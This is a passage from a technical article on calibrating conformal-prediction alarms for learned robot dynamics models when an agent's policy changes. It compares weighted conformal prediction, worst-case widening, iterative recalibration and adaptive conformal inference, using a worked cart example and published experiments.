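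If an agent keeps learning after calibration, its policy changes with every update. For example, if the cart earns more reward for faster deliveries, it may drive fast more and more often. Its exceedance rate then rises gradually from 10% towards 29%, much as it would if a bearing were wearing out.

An agent that plans with its dynamics model also acts differently from the policy that collected the data. Wang and colleagues consider this mismatch inherent in planning. Their controller optimizes its actions using a predictor trained on earlier recordings.

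When the model is imperfect, planning can also favor actions whose results the model overestimates. Suppose the slow cart's planner compares ten pushes that would actually all lead to the same velocity, and the model's error for each push has a standard deviation of 0.05. The planner picks the push with the highest predicted velocity, which the model usually overestimates, by 0.08 on average. If the manufacturer calibrated a 90% interval with randomly chosen pushes, the planner's choices would raise the exceedance rate to about 16%. More calibration data from random pushes wouldn't change this.

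People and other machines may react to the agent. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a self-driving car and a pedestrian. The pedestrian's next position depends on where both of them are, what the car does and what the pedestrian intends. A pedestrian who would cross in front of a slow car may wait if the car accelerates.

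Whether a change in a car's policy counts as a policy shift or a dynamics shift depends on what the state includes. If the state includes both the car and the pedestrian, the transition kernel can stay the same while the new policy leads to different encounters. In a model of the pedestrian alone, the new policy would appear as a change in how pedestrians walk. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use a fixed prediction of the pedestrian's path, while Wang and colleagues make the predicted path depend on the car's planned actions.

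A policy can also change the dynamics themselves. If local pedestrians learn over several weeks that the car always yields, they may start stepping out earlier in otherwise identical situations. An alarm for changed dynamics would then be correct, even though the car's policy caused the change.

### When the alarm selects the data

When an alarm hands control to someone else or to a fallback controller, the transitions the main policy would have produced next do not happen. The main policy's log then contains only what happened before the alarm.

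Suppose a customer's policy plans 20 slow steps followed by 20 fast ones, and the first exceedance of the constant interval ends the drive. On a healthy cart, a third of drives reach the fast stretch, and those that do last about two more steps. The average drive logs 12.5 slow steps and 0.6 fast ones. Nearly every drive ends in one exceedance, so the logged rate is about one exceedance per 13 steps, or 7.6%. If exceedances did not end drives, the rate would be 29%.

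An engineer who reads only this log would conclude that the interval is too wide. Recalibrating on the logged steps would shrink the half-width from 0.19 to 0.18, but the half-width would have to be 0.38 to cover 90% of the steps the policy plans. The narrower interval would trigger the alarm even sooner, and the next log would contain even fewer fast steps.

Handing control to a different controller at the first alarm does not affect the per-episode guarantee on that alarm, as long as the manufacturer set the threshold from the largest score in each complete calibration episode. The main policy chooses every action until the first alarm, so a monitored drive raises an alarm exactly when the same drive would have raised one without a handover. The guarantee does not cover later steps, because a different controller produces them.

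*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) describes a system with this kind of handover. When an anomaly score indicates that a drone's camera-based perception has become unreliable, a fallback controller takes over and uses only the measurements that remain reliable, for example to land the drone. The drone must not land in trees or on a road, so the normal controller plans a route that keeps a safe landing within reach. Preparing for an alarm thus changes the flight data even when no alarm goes off. Engineers calibrating a monitor for such a drone should record the calibration flights with this modified controller, not the original one.

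Handovers can also affect how researchers measure detectors. Prashant and colleagues end a test episode as soon as their detector raises an alarm, so the detector partly determines which transitions the test includes. Mittag and colleagues avoid this by running each detector on recorded episodes, where it cannot influence the agent.

### Calibration and policy in a circle

Recalibrating under the new policy works if the policy then stays the same, but some policies use the calibrated region to decide what to do. The policy in *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* receives the conformal threshold as an input, alongside the observation and the prediction. A new threshold can change the agent's behaviour, which changes the prediction errors and makes the threshold out of date.

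Suppose the cart's planner considers a wide interval a reason for caution. It drives fast half the time when the interval extends less than 0.30 to either side, and a tenth of the time otherwise. The manufacturer recalibrates after each change, with unlimited data:

| Half-width in use | Resulting share of fast steps | Exceedances | Half-width after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 50% | 29% | 0.38 |
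| 0.38 | 10% | 2% | 0.19 |

The two rows alternate forever. Each calibration is correct for the data it uses, but the exceedance rate is always 29% or 2%, never the intended 10%. The dynamics never change. If the planner adjusted its speed gradually instead of switching at 0.30, recalibration would leave some half-width unchanged, but repeated recalibration might not converge to it.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues call this a "chicken-and-egg" problem, and Wang and colleagues call it a "logical deadlock". In the pedestrian example, the car might start with a safety radius of 2 metres around the pedestrian's predicted path. If recorded pedestrians stray less than this, an engineer would want to shrink the radius. The car could then pass closer, but pedestrians may react more strongly to a closer car. The recordings don't show how they would react, because the car was keeping its distance at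 the time.

*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same circular dependence in general terms and lists several recent approaches to it, some of which limit how much a policy update can change the scores.

A monitor that only writes to a log avoids this circularity because its threshold never affects the policy. The circularity arises when the agent takes the threshold as an input, slows down after an exceedance, or learns from drives that the alarm cut short.

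### What a frozen policy changes

A defender of these alarms can reply that many deployed policies do not change. If the manufacturer calibrates with the same frozen policy that the customer will use, a policy shift can't explain a change in the scores. For whole episodes, this reply is correct. The probability of an episode is

$$P(s_0,a_0,s_1,\dots) = p_0(s_0)\prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,K(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t),$$

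where $p_0$ is the distribution of starting states. If $\pi$ is the same in calibration and deployment, the distribution of episodes can change only if $p_0$ or $K$ changes. When the agent sees sensor readings instead of the true state, a sensor fault is another possible cause. In each case, something about the environment has changed, including the agent's own body.

The main benchmarks keep the policy fixed. Danesh and Fern train one policy per environment and use it for all runs, whether or not the environment has been altered. Mittag and colleagues use a single saved policy in LunarLander for calibration and every test. The objection about policy shift therefore doesn't apply to their detection results. But neither benchmark tests a new policy in an unaltered environment, so the results don't show how often these detectors would raise a false alarm after a software update.

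Even with a frozen policy, the exceedance rate can vary within an episode. If the policy always ends its drives with a fast stretch, the constant interval's exceedance rate rises from 5% to 52% during that stretch in every healthy drive. The distribution of episodes has not changed, so the operator needs an episode-level or time-varying threshold.

One unusual episode may also be part of normal variation. In the model used by Sinha and colleagues, a hidden environment variable takes a random value at the start of each episode and affects the disturbances and sensor readings. If this variable were the weather and one in ten calibration drives was wet, a single wet drive in deployment would be unremarkable, even if its scores were far above those of the dry drives. Ten wet drives in a row would be good evidence that the environment had changed, perhaps because the rainy season had started.

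Even good evidence that the environment has changed doesn't show that the dynamics have changed. A customer may keep the frozen policy but start every drive at the top of a ramp, or set destinations farther away so that the cart spends more time at high speed. This changes the distribution of starting states or tasks, and the exceedance rate rises even though $K$ is the same. To rule this out, the manufacturer has to calibrate on the starting points and destinations the customer will use.

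A frozen policy must keep more than its neural network weights fixed. If the policy explores at random, the amount of randomness must stay the same. If it has memory, that memory must start each drive as it did in calibration. If it plans with the dynamics model, updating that model changes the policy, even if the planning code stays the same. A manufacturer that updates its carts' software every month would have to record new calibration drives each time, or find a way to reuse the old ones.

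## Restoring coverage for a new policy

Old calibration transitions are still good evidence of how a machine responds to each action in each state, and only their proportions are wrong under a new policy. Weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019, corrects the proportions by counting some transitions more than others. In an October 2026 preprint, Mittal and Gupta apply it to learned dynamics models when the agent's policy changes.

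### How much each old transition counts

The weight of a transition is its likelihood ratio, which says how many times as often it occurs under the new policy as under the old one:

$$w = \frac{d_{\text{new}}(s)\,\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)\,K(s'\mid s,a)}{d_{\text{old}}(s)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)\,K(s'\mid s,a)} = \frac{d_{\text{new}}(s)}{d_{\text{old}}(s)}\cdot\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)}.$$

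The transition kernel cancels because it is the same under both policies. The weight therefore depends only on the state and the action, and the monitor can compute it before the next state arrives.

The action factor is easy to compute if both policies' action probabilities are known. The state-occupancy factor is harder because it depends on which states the machine reaches, so it has to be estimated for every decision after the first in an episode.

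Mittal and Gupta estimate the whole ratio with a classifier. They train it on equal numbers of state-action pairs from both policies to predict which policy each pair came from. If the classifier gives a pair a probability $h$ of coming from the new policy, the pair's estimated weight is $h/(1-h)$, so a pair with $h = 0.8$ gets a weight of 4.

### The weighted quantile

Ordinary conformal prediction relies on the new score being equally likely to take any rank. To see what replaces this, imagine $n+1$ transitions on a table, of which $n$ are old and one is new, without labels. If transition $i$ is the new one, the joint density of the collection is the product of all the old densities, multiplied by $w_i$. The probability that it is the new one is therefore

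$$P(i \text{ is new}) = \frac{w_i}{w_1+\dots+w_{n+1}}.$$

When all weights are equal, this is $1/(n+1)$, as before. The weighted method uses these shares as follows:

1. Compute the calibration scores with the frozen model.
2. For a new state and action, compute the weight $w_{n+1}$ and divide all $n+1$ weights by their total.
3. Assign the new transition's share to a score of infinity, because its real score is still unknown.
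4. Starting from the smallest score, add up the shares until they reach $1-\alpha$. The score at which this happens is the threshold.

If the calibration transitions are independent and the weights are correct, the region contains the next state on at least $1-\alpha$ of the new policy's steps, averaged over calibration sets. Coverage can still differ between states.

The mass at infinity matters most for states and actions that are more common under the new policy than the old one. Suppose a cart drives fast on half its steps under the new policy, up from a tenth under the old one. Fast transitions then get a weight of 5 and slow ones 5/9. With 90 slow and nine fast calibration transitions, a new fast step puts 5% of the total weight at infinity, so its 95% interval is only just finite and its 99% interval is infinite. A new slow step puts about 0.6% there, so its 99% interval is finite.

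### The right null hypothesis for a dynamics alarm

The shares also give a weighted p-value:

$$p = \frac{w_{n+1} + \sum_{i \le n:\,S_i \ge S_{n+1}} w_i}{w_1+\dots+w_{n+1}}.$$

An exceedance again occurs exactly when $p \le \alpha$. The ordinary p-value tests the null hypothesis that neither the policy nor the kernel has changed, while the weighted p-value allows for the new policy and tests only whether the kernel is the same. If the weights are right and exceedances still occur on far more than 10% of steps, the change of policy can't be the reason.

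A changed kernel would add a third factor to the likelihood ratio, $K_{\text{new}}/K_{\text{old}}$, which depends on the next state. The weights omit this factor, so its effect remains visible in the exceedances. The classifier must therefore never receive a pair's next state, because it would learn the fault as part of the difference between the policies and the alarm would stop firing.

Weighting is unnecessary if the machine running the new policy is known to be healthy, because the run that collects states and actions also records outcomes, which can be used for calibration directly. But a customer's machine might be worn, and calibrating on its outcomes would widen the region until the wear looked normal. Weighting avoids this by using only the states and actions from the customer's machine and taking the scores from a healthy one.

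Weighted calibration hides one sign of a fault. If a stuck actuator drives a lander into unusual states, the weights correct for those states as if the policy had caused them, so the alarm depends only on what happens in them.

The recorded state must also include every variable that the policy can influence and that affects the next state. For example, if driving a motor hard warms it and the recorded state omits its temperature, the distribution of the next state given the recorded state will differ between policies. The weighted alarm will then signal changed dynamics even though the machine is healthy.

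### A robot arm's movements, reweighted

Mittal and Gupta tested the method on DINO-WM, a released world model, without retraining it. The model takes two camera frames and a robot's actions and predicts the next frame as features from DINOv2, a vision network. The nonconformity score is the root-mean-square difference between the predicted and observed features. The data are 192 transitions from 15 episodes of a real Franka robot arm picking, pushing and folding objects.

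No new policy controlled the arm. Instead, Mittal and Gupta drew transitions from the pool with two sets of probabilities. They ranked the transitions by the size of the arm's movement, on a scale $g$ from −1 to 1, and set

$$P_{\text{old}}(i) \propto e^{-\lambda g_i}, \qquad P_{\text{new}}(i) \propto e^{\lambda g_i}.$$

Under the old law, small movements are more likely than large ones, and under the new law the reverse is true. At $\lambda = 1.5$, the largest movement is 20 times as likely under the new law as under the old. The model's errors grow with the size of the movement (correlation 0.80), so the new law produces larger scores.

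Each trial used 500 transitions from the old distribution for calibration and 10,000 from the new one for testing. The table gives the average coverage over 50 trials at a nominal 90%. The effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, is roughly the number of equally weighted transitions that would be as informative as the 500 weighted ones. It is computed from the learned weights without a cap.

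| Shift $\lambda$ | No weights | Exact weights | Learned weights | Learned weights, capped at 5 | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.2% | 90.2% | 90.3% | 90.3% | 500 |
| 0.5 | 81.6% | 90.5% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 366 |
| 1 | 69.0% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 90.8% | 175 |
| 1.5 | 55.0% | 91.0% | 90.9% | 83.8% | 73 |

Learned weights restore coverage even under the strongest shift, but with an effective sample size of 73, a few heavily weighted transitions determine the threshold.

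The test is easier than a real change of policy in several ways. Every transition keeps its one recorded outcome, so the kernel is unchanged by construction. Calibration and test draws come from the same 192 transitions, so the trials don't measure how well the threshold works on other transitions. The logarithm of the true ratio is a linear function of $g$, so the logistic regression that Mittal and Gupta used, with $g$ as its only input, could represent the ratio exactly. After a real policy change, a classifier would have to compare whole images and actions, and it might not have the right form.

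The results are therefore good evidence that an unweighted region can fail badly, and they confirm that the arithmetic of weighting works on scores from a real robot. They don't show how accurately anyone can estimate the weights for a real new policy. Mittal and Gupta also didn't change the dynamics, so the experiment doesn't measure a detection rate.

Weighting makes the alarm less sensitive because it raises the threshold, which went from 0.94 without weights to 1.28 with learned weights at $\lambda = 1.5$. Scores in the pool range from 0.38 to 1.46. If a fault doubled the error of a small movement from 0.5 to 1.0, the error would exceed the unweighted threshold but not the weighted one.

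A better score avoids much of this loss. For the cart that drives fast half the time, weighting the plain prediction errors widens the interval from ±0.19 to ±0.38, so the worn bearing causes an exceedance on 9% of slow steps instead of 72%. If the manufacturer first divides the errors by the noise expected at each speed, the bearing causes an exceedance on 80% of slow steps, with the same overall false-alarm rate of 10% per step.

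### The price of wrong weights

Wrong weights still give a valid region, but for the wrong mix of states and actions. Let $Q$ be the law of transitions under the new policy and $\hat Q$ the law for which the estimated weights would be exact. Mittal and Gupta prove that

$$\text{coverage under } Q \;\ge\; 1-\alpha-\mathrm{TV}(Q,\hat Q),$$

as long as the data used to fit the weights are independent of the calibration set. The proof is short. Coverage under $\hat Q$ is at least $1-\alpha$, and replacing $\hat Q$ with $Q$ changes the probability of a miss by at most the total variation. For an alarm on every exceedance, the false-alarm rate per step is at most $\alpha$ plus the total variation.

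Capping the weights increases the effective sample size but reduces coverage. At $\lambda = 1.5$, a cap of 5 raised the effective sample size from 73 to 125 but increased the total variation from 0.9% to 18.7%. Guaranteed coverage fell to about 71%, and measured coverage fell to 83.8%. The threshold shrank only from 1.28 to 1.23, while false alarms rose from 9% to 16% of steps.

Outside an experiment, nobody knows the total variation. Mittal and Gupta bound it using the classifier's regret $\Delta$, which is the amount by which its average log loss exceeds the lowest achievable value. If the classifier's probabilities stay between $\gamma$ and $1-\gamma$, then

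$$\mathrm{TV}(Q,\hat Q) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\,|w-\hat w| \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt{2\Delta}}{\gamma}.$$

The bound is loose. In the experiment, the regret was below 0.0001 and $\gamma$ was 0.05, yet the guaranteed coverage under the strongest shift was only 66.5%, compared with 89.1% from the exact total variation. Mittal and Gupta knew the regret only because they had designed the shift. An operator would have to bound it from held-out data.

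### Where the policies do not overlap

If the new policy reaches a state and action that the old policy never produced, the likelihood ratio is infinite. The new transition then gets 100% of the weight, and its prediction region contains every possible next state. The monitor therefore can't raise an alarm at that step, whether or not there is a fault.

A classifier that caps its probabilities assigns a finite weight even to steps where the old policy never went, so the prediction region is finite, but its nominal coverage isn't guaranteed. Suppose 20% of the new policy's steps lie where the old policy never went. Reweighting the old data can't put any probability on those steps, so the total variation distance between the reweighted data and the new policy's steps is at least 0.2. A nominal 90% region then has guaranteed coverage of at most 70%.

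Deterministic policies make this problem common. If the old policy always pushes the cart by 0.10 in some state and the new one always pushes it by 0.11, the two have no action in common in that state, even if the outcomes are similar. Manufacturers can prepare by adding some randomness to the actions while they record calibration data. If the old policy tries each of ten possible pushes at least 2% of the time, the action factor never exceeds 50. A monitor should also report steps with an infinite region as untested, because an operator might otherwise take the lack of an alarm as evidence that the dynamics haven't changed.

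### Weights for a whole episode

The weighted guarantee limits false alarms per step. For a limit per episode, the manufacturer could weight the largest score of each calibration episode instead. The occupancy factor disappears, because the kernel and the starting distribution cancel from the probability of a whole episode:

$$w(\text{episode}) = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

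This product varies enormously. Suppose the old policy chooses between two pushes with equal probability at every step, and the new one chooses them with probabilities 60% and 40%. Each factor is then 1.2 or 0.8, and its average square is 1.04. Over 500 steps, the average square of the product is $1.04^{500}$, or about 330 million, so it would take roughly that many recorded episodes to provide as much information as one episode from the new policy.

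A union bound over steps doesn't help much. It allows only a tiny false-alarm rate at each step, and the prediction region is infinite whenever the new transition's share of the total weight exceeds that rate.

### Widening the region instead of weighting

Wang and colleagues avoid estimating weights by allowing for the worst-case new policy. They divide the predictor's possible inputs into cells and calibrate each cell separately. They assume that for any two inputs $x$ and $x'$ in the same cell, the total variation distance between the score distributions is at most $L_R\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$. A new policy can then shift the score distribution in a cell of diameter $D$ by at most $\delta = L_R D$, so the method uses the $1-\alpha+\delta$ quantile of the cell's old scores.

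For nominal coverage of 90% and $\delta = 0.05$, this is the 95% quantile, which would cut detection of the worn bearing at low speed from 80% to 71%. With $\delta = 0.09$, it is the 99% quantile, which would cut detection to 47%. If $\delta$ reaches 0.10, the method offers no guarantee. The alarm loses this sensitivity even if the new policy hardly differs from the old one.

Smaller cells reduce $\delta$ but contain fewer calibration scores. The guarantee also depends on $L_R$, which describes an unknown law. If the guess for $L_R$ is too small, the region will be too narrow, without any warning. In simulated driving among pedestrians who react to the car, Wang and colleagues report success rates above 99.5% and higher average speeds than competing methods. These results are evidence about the planner, which can succeed even if its regions are much too wide to be useful as an alarm.

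### Policies that learn from the calibration data

Calibration is also harder when an agent trains on its own records, because its new policy depends on the transitions that the manufacturer wants to use for calibration. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) traces the theory of this problem to a 2022 paper by Fannjiang and others, who called it feedback covariate shift. Under this shift, the inputs follow a new distribution that depends on earlier data, while the distribution of the outcome for a given input stays the same. The 2022 paper dealt with one round of learning. In 2024, Prinster and others extended the coverage guarantee to agents that learn over many rounds, a setting called multi-step feedback covariate shift.

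The argument with unlabelled transitions on a table still works, but the order of the transitions now matters. With $f$ for the joint density of the transitions in a given order,

$$P(i \text{ came last}) = \frac{\sum_{\text{orders that end with } i} f(\text{order})}{\sum_{\text{all orders}} f(\text{order})}.$$

If each outcome depends only on its own input, the outcome distributions cancel as before, leaving the probability that the agent would have chosen the next input after learning from the earlier transitions in a given order. A designer who knows the learning algorithm can compute this in principle, but the calculation has to consider every order, and ten transitions already have 3.6 million.

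The assumption suits an agent that can choose any input at any time, such as a program that proposes molecules for a laboratory to test, but not a cart, whose next state results from its last action. Most orderings of a cart's transitions are physically impossible, and the probabilities of the others depend on the kernel. For an alarm, the weights also have the same drawback as before, because uneven weights reduce the effective number of scores and make some thresholds infinite.

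These guarantees hold for a given learning procedure. If an engineer uses the resulting regions to select a policy, the choice creates a new dependence on the calibration data and the guarantee no longer applies. Conformal policy control addresses this case. It starts with a policy that is known to be safe and a new, untested one. To estimate the average loss under the new policy, it multiplies each loss $\ell$ in the safe policy's data by a weight $w$:

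$$\text{average loss under the new policy} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{safe}}[w\,\ell], \qquad w = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{safe}}(a\mid x)}.$$

Here $x$ is the context, which is what the agent observes before it acts.

The method then puts a cap $\beta$ on the likelihood ratio. Raising the cap moves the deployed policy from close to the safe policy to close to the new one. Prinster and colleagues search from small caps to large ones and require every cap up to the chosen one to have an acceptable estimated loss, with a conservative adjustment. Simply picking the largest cap with an acceptable estimated loss would favour estimates that happen to be too low. At run time, the agent proposes actions and randomly rejects some of them to respect the cap.

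The guarantee limits the average loss. It holds for finite samples if the environment is stationary, the loss is bounded and varies smoothly, and the calibration procedure is stable, meaning that replacing one data point changes its result only a little. Prinster and colleagues tested the approach on medical question answering, constrained active learning, and biological sequence design. In the last task, moderate limits on risk even improved the results, because the agent wasted fewer evaluations on infeasible designs.

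An alarm could use the same idea with exceedances as the loss. The cap would then keep the new policy's false-alarm rate low without widening the region, so the monitor would stay just as sensitive in each state, but the new policy could not move as far from the old one. The equation above also assumes that the contexts $x$ follow the same distribution under both policies. For a robot's states, this holds only at the start of an episode, and none of the three experiments involved a robot.

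### Limiting how far the scores can move

Another approach bounds how much a policy update can change an episode's score. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) studies controllers that keep a system safe despite errors in its learned dynamics model. The controller allows for a model error of up to $r$, and the score is the largest model error in an episode. Changing $r$ changes the controller, which changes the errors, so calibration is circular in the way the previous section described.

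Their small example shows how badly a single calibration can fail. The state $x$ starts between 0 and 1 and must stay at or above zero. The model predicts that a control $u$ moves the state at a rate of $u$, but the true rate is $-(1+x)\,u$, so the model has the direction wrong. The calibration policy always applies $u = -0.3$, which happens to increase $x$, so every calibration episode is safe. The 90% quantile of the largest error over two seconds is 1.34.

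A controller that relies on this number applies a positive control, because the model predicts that this will keep $x$ up, but $x$ actually falls. The model error is at least 2.5 from the first moment, whatever the starting point. Coverage therefore drops from 90% to zero and every episode becomes unsafe, even though the dynamics have not changed.

To prevent this, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues assume a limit on the sensitivity of the scores. From the same starting state, two policies may produce scores that differ by at most $\beta_T$ times the largest difference between their actions. If $q_j$ is the conformal threshold from episodes under the current policy, the next one is safe to use with

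$$r_{j+1} \ge q_j + \beta_T\,\lVert \pi_{j+1}-\pi_j\rVert.$$

The new policy depends on $r_{j+1}$, so the unknown appears on both sides. If the policy's actions change by at most $L_U$ per unit change in $r$, the product $\kappa = \beta_T L_U$ limits the feedback, and for $\kappa < 1$ the smallest solution is

$$r_{j+1} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{q_j+\kappa r_j}{1+\kappa} & \text{if } q_j < r_j,\\[8pt] \dfrac{q_j-\kappa r_j}{1-\kappa} & \text{if } q_j \ge r_j.\end{cases}$$

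Their proof that repeated updates settle down requires $\kappa < 1/3$.

One experiment used a simulated maze with 17 obstacles, 200 calibration episodes per update, a nominal coverage of 90% and $\kappa = 0.3$. The value of $r$ settled at about 2.38 within two updates, and the region covered 99.8% of test episodes. Coverage was 87.2% when recalibrating without the extra allowance and 66.8% when calibrating only once. All three controllers avoided collisions. On an inverted pendulum, a single calibration was enough.

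Much of the excess coverage in the maze comes from the method's added protection against an unlucky calibration set, not from the policy. To provide this protection with 95% confidence, the method takes the 198th smallest score from 200 episodes instead of the 181st. Such a region would have produced false alarms in about one healthy episode in 500 instead of one in ten, but it would also have missed more faults.

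Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues tested the first version of the method, from the work on cars and pedestrians, in a simulation with five other quadcopters. They started with a safety radius of 8 metres. The first calibration showed that 1.31 metres would have been enough under the current policy, but with $\kappa = 0.6$ the rule allowed them to reduce the radius only to 3.82 metres. An alarm with that radius would have missed errors up to nearly three times the calibrated threshold. By the fifth update, the radius was about 1.02 metres, although $\kappa$ was too large for the convergence proof to apply.

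The other quadcopters hardly reacted to the change of policy, and simple recalibration also kept its coverage. In the simulation with a pedestrian who moves away from the car, the coverage of simple recalibration fell almost to zero in the early rounds, while the robust method's coverage stayed at or above the target and its radius settled at about 0.78.

Since the score covers a whole episode, this method limits false alarms per episode, which step-by-step weighting can't do efficiently. It also needs no overlap between the policies. However, it requires $\beta_T$, a property of the true dynamics that nobody knows exactly. The theoretical value of $\beta_T$ grows exponentially with the length of the episode. If a system can double a small difference in position every second, the allowance can grow about a thousandfold over ten seconds. Engineers can estimate $\beta_T$ from data, but then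 the guarantee also depends on that estimate.

### Recalibrating until the region settles

Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, iterate instead of adding a safety allowance. They run the current policy, recalibrate, move the threshold most of the way towards its new value, and repeat until the threshold stops changing. At such a fixed point, the region is calibrated to the data that the policy produces.

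The convergence proof requires each round to bring any two starting thresholds closer together. Let $L_{\text{CP}}$ bound the change in the threshold per unit change in the distribution of trajectories, and let $L_{\text{MPC}}$ bound the change in the distribution per unit change in the threshold. Changes in the distribution are measured by Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If $L_{\text{CP}} L_{\text{MPC}} < 1$, the rounds converge to a unique fixed point.

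Binny and Dixit argue that $L_{\text{CP}}$ is at most 1 under mild conditions, but a small change in the error distribution can make a quantile jump. Suppose the largest error is 0.1 in 90% of trajectories and 1.0 in the rest, so the 90% quantile is 0.1. If another 1% of trajectories move from 0.1 to 1.0, the Wasserstein distance between the old and new error distributions is only 0.009, but the quantile rises by 0.9. The convergence proof therefore needs a stronger condition on the errors than the paper suggests.

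The simulations had two or three vehicles that avoid each other. The table shows the share of predictions in which a vehicle's actual position fell outside its predicted region. The one-off calibration used 1,000 trajectories, and the repeated calibration used 250 in each of four rounds.

| Vehicles | Target | Calibrated once | Recalibrated | Recalibrated and retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | at most 15% | 0.3% | 12.4% | 4.1% |
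| Three | at most 10% | 40.4% | 11.0% | 7.1% |

A policy change can thus push the error rate in either direction. With two vehicles, the region from a single calibration was so wide that an alarm using it would almost never have gone off. With three, the alarm would have gone off on two in five predictions. In the three-vehicle test, however, all the vehicles changed planners, so each also faced others that behaved differently from before.

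With three vehicles, recalibration alone narrowly missed its target. It met the stopping rule after four rounds, but the regions began to change again when Binny and Dixit ran more rounds, which suggests an unstable fixed point. Retraining the predictor in each round worked better, with 97% of trips successful, compared with 88.5% after a single calibration.

Once the region has settled, this method reduces an alarm's sensitivity the least, because it adds no allowance to the threshold. However, it gives no guarantee for earlier rounds. Like the method of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, it also needs new trajectories from a healthy system in every round. If a bearing wears out between two rounds, the next calibration widens the region to fit the worn bearing, and any retraining fits the model to it too.

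## Regions that adapt during deployment

Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) corrects the region after every step in deployment instead of in rounds, using data from the machine whether or not it is healthy. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) developed the method for data whose distribution changes in unknown ways. ACI needs no weights or knowledge of the policy, but it adapts to a worn bearing as readily as to a new driving style.

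### A level that moves after every step

ACI keeps the target exceedance rate $\alpha$ fixed and adds a working level $\alpha_t$. The region at step $t$ uses the $1-\alpha_t$ quantile of the calibration scores. If $\text{err}_t$ is 1 for an exceedance and 0 otherwise, the update is

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t).$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and Gibbs and Candès's step size of $\gamma = 0.005$, an exceedance lowers the level by 0.0045, which widens the next region. Each time step without an exceedance raises the level by 0.0005. These changes cancel out when one time step in ten is an exceedance.

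Adding up the updates over $T$ steps and rearranging gives

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T \text{err}_t - \alpha = \frac{\alpha_1-\alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma T}.$$

The right-hand side shrinks towards zero as long as the level can't drift away. Below zero, the region contains every possible state, so there are no exceedances and the level rises again. Above one, the region is empty, so every step is an exceedance and the level falls. The level therefore stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$, and

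$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T \text{err}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max\{\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1\}+\gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

For a 500-step drive that starts at $\alpha_1 = 0.1$, this bound only guarantees an exceedance rate within 36 percentage points of 10%. The limit on too many exceedances is much tighter. The level can fall by at most 0.105, so the drive can have at most 21 more exceedances than the intended 50. *Conformal Decision Theory* (Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) proves one-sided bounds like this for a wider class of methods, including some that adjust a robot's decisions directly.

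The derivation uses no probabilities, so it doesn't need exchangeable data, a fixed policy or fixed dynamics. It also holds in closed loop, where the region influences the agent's next action and so the next observation. It does need the true outcome after each prediction. An agent that predicts its next observation observes that outcome automatically, but *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation* (2026) points out that a controller for a continuous-time system can't directly observe the error in its dynamics model.

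*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the guarantee as weaker than the usual one because it holds only on average over the data stream. A method could satisfy a 90% guarantee without looking at the data, by predicting every possible state on nine steps out of ten and no state on the tenth.

ACI does far better than that in practice. Gibbs and Candès tested it on predictions of stock volatility and of the 2020 US presidential vote in about 3,000 counties. In both tests, local coverage stayed about as close to 90% as it would with independent errors, while coverage with a fixed level at times drifted far from 90%, for example for Fannie Mae shares in the 2008 financial crisis. ACI's local coverage still depended on the score, and it swung widely when they stopped dividing the volatility errors by the predicted volatility. Neither test was closed-loop, since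 the predictions didn't affect share prices or votes.

### The alarm goes quiet

Suppose the manufacturer calibrates the cart's constant interval on the old policy, which drives slowly 90% of the time, and keeps that calibration set. The bearing then wears out, which reduces the velocity by 0.25 at every step. The table shows approximately how ACI behaves over time, ignoring chance fluctuations.

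| Steps since the fault | Level $\alpha_t$ | Half-width | Probability of an exceedance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.19 | 71% |
| 10 | 0.072 | 0.22 | 62% |
| 20 | 0.049 | 0.26 | 48% |
| 50 | 0.022 | 0.37 | 15% |
| 100 | 0.019 | 0.39 | 10% |

The worn cart produces about 26 exceedances in the first 100 steps, compared with 71 for a fixed interval. After that, it produces ten per 100 steps, the same as a healthy cart, although the bearing is still broken. To notice the change from the recent exceedance rate, an operator has to look within the first few dozen steps. If the bearing wears out gradually over 10,000 steps, the rate may never rise noticeably. The level falls by the same total amount, which takes only about 16 extra exceedances, so the rate over the whole period is 10.2%.

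The average exceedance rate can also be on target when many of the regions are useless. If the cart always drove slowly, during calibration and afterwards, almost no calibration error would be as large as the new errors, and the level would hover around zero. The region would then be infinite on about six steps in ten, and about a quarter of the remaining steps would be exceedances, which still gives a long-run rate of 10%.

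### What is left to monitor

An operator could watch the level $\alpha_t$ instead. Each exceedance lowers it by a fixed amount, so it serves as a running tally of exceedances, and on the worn cart it stays near 0.02 while the fault lasts. But this works only if the calibration set stays fixed. In their stock experiment, Gibbs and Candès recomputed the quantiles from the last 1,250 trading days. If the cart did the same with its recent steps, errors from the worn bearing would gradually fill the window, and the level would climb back to 0.1.

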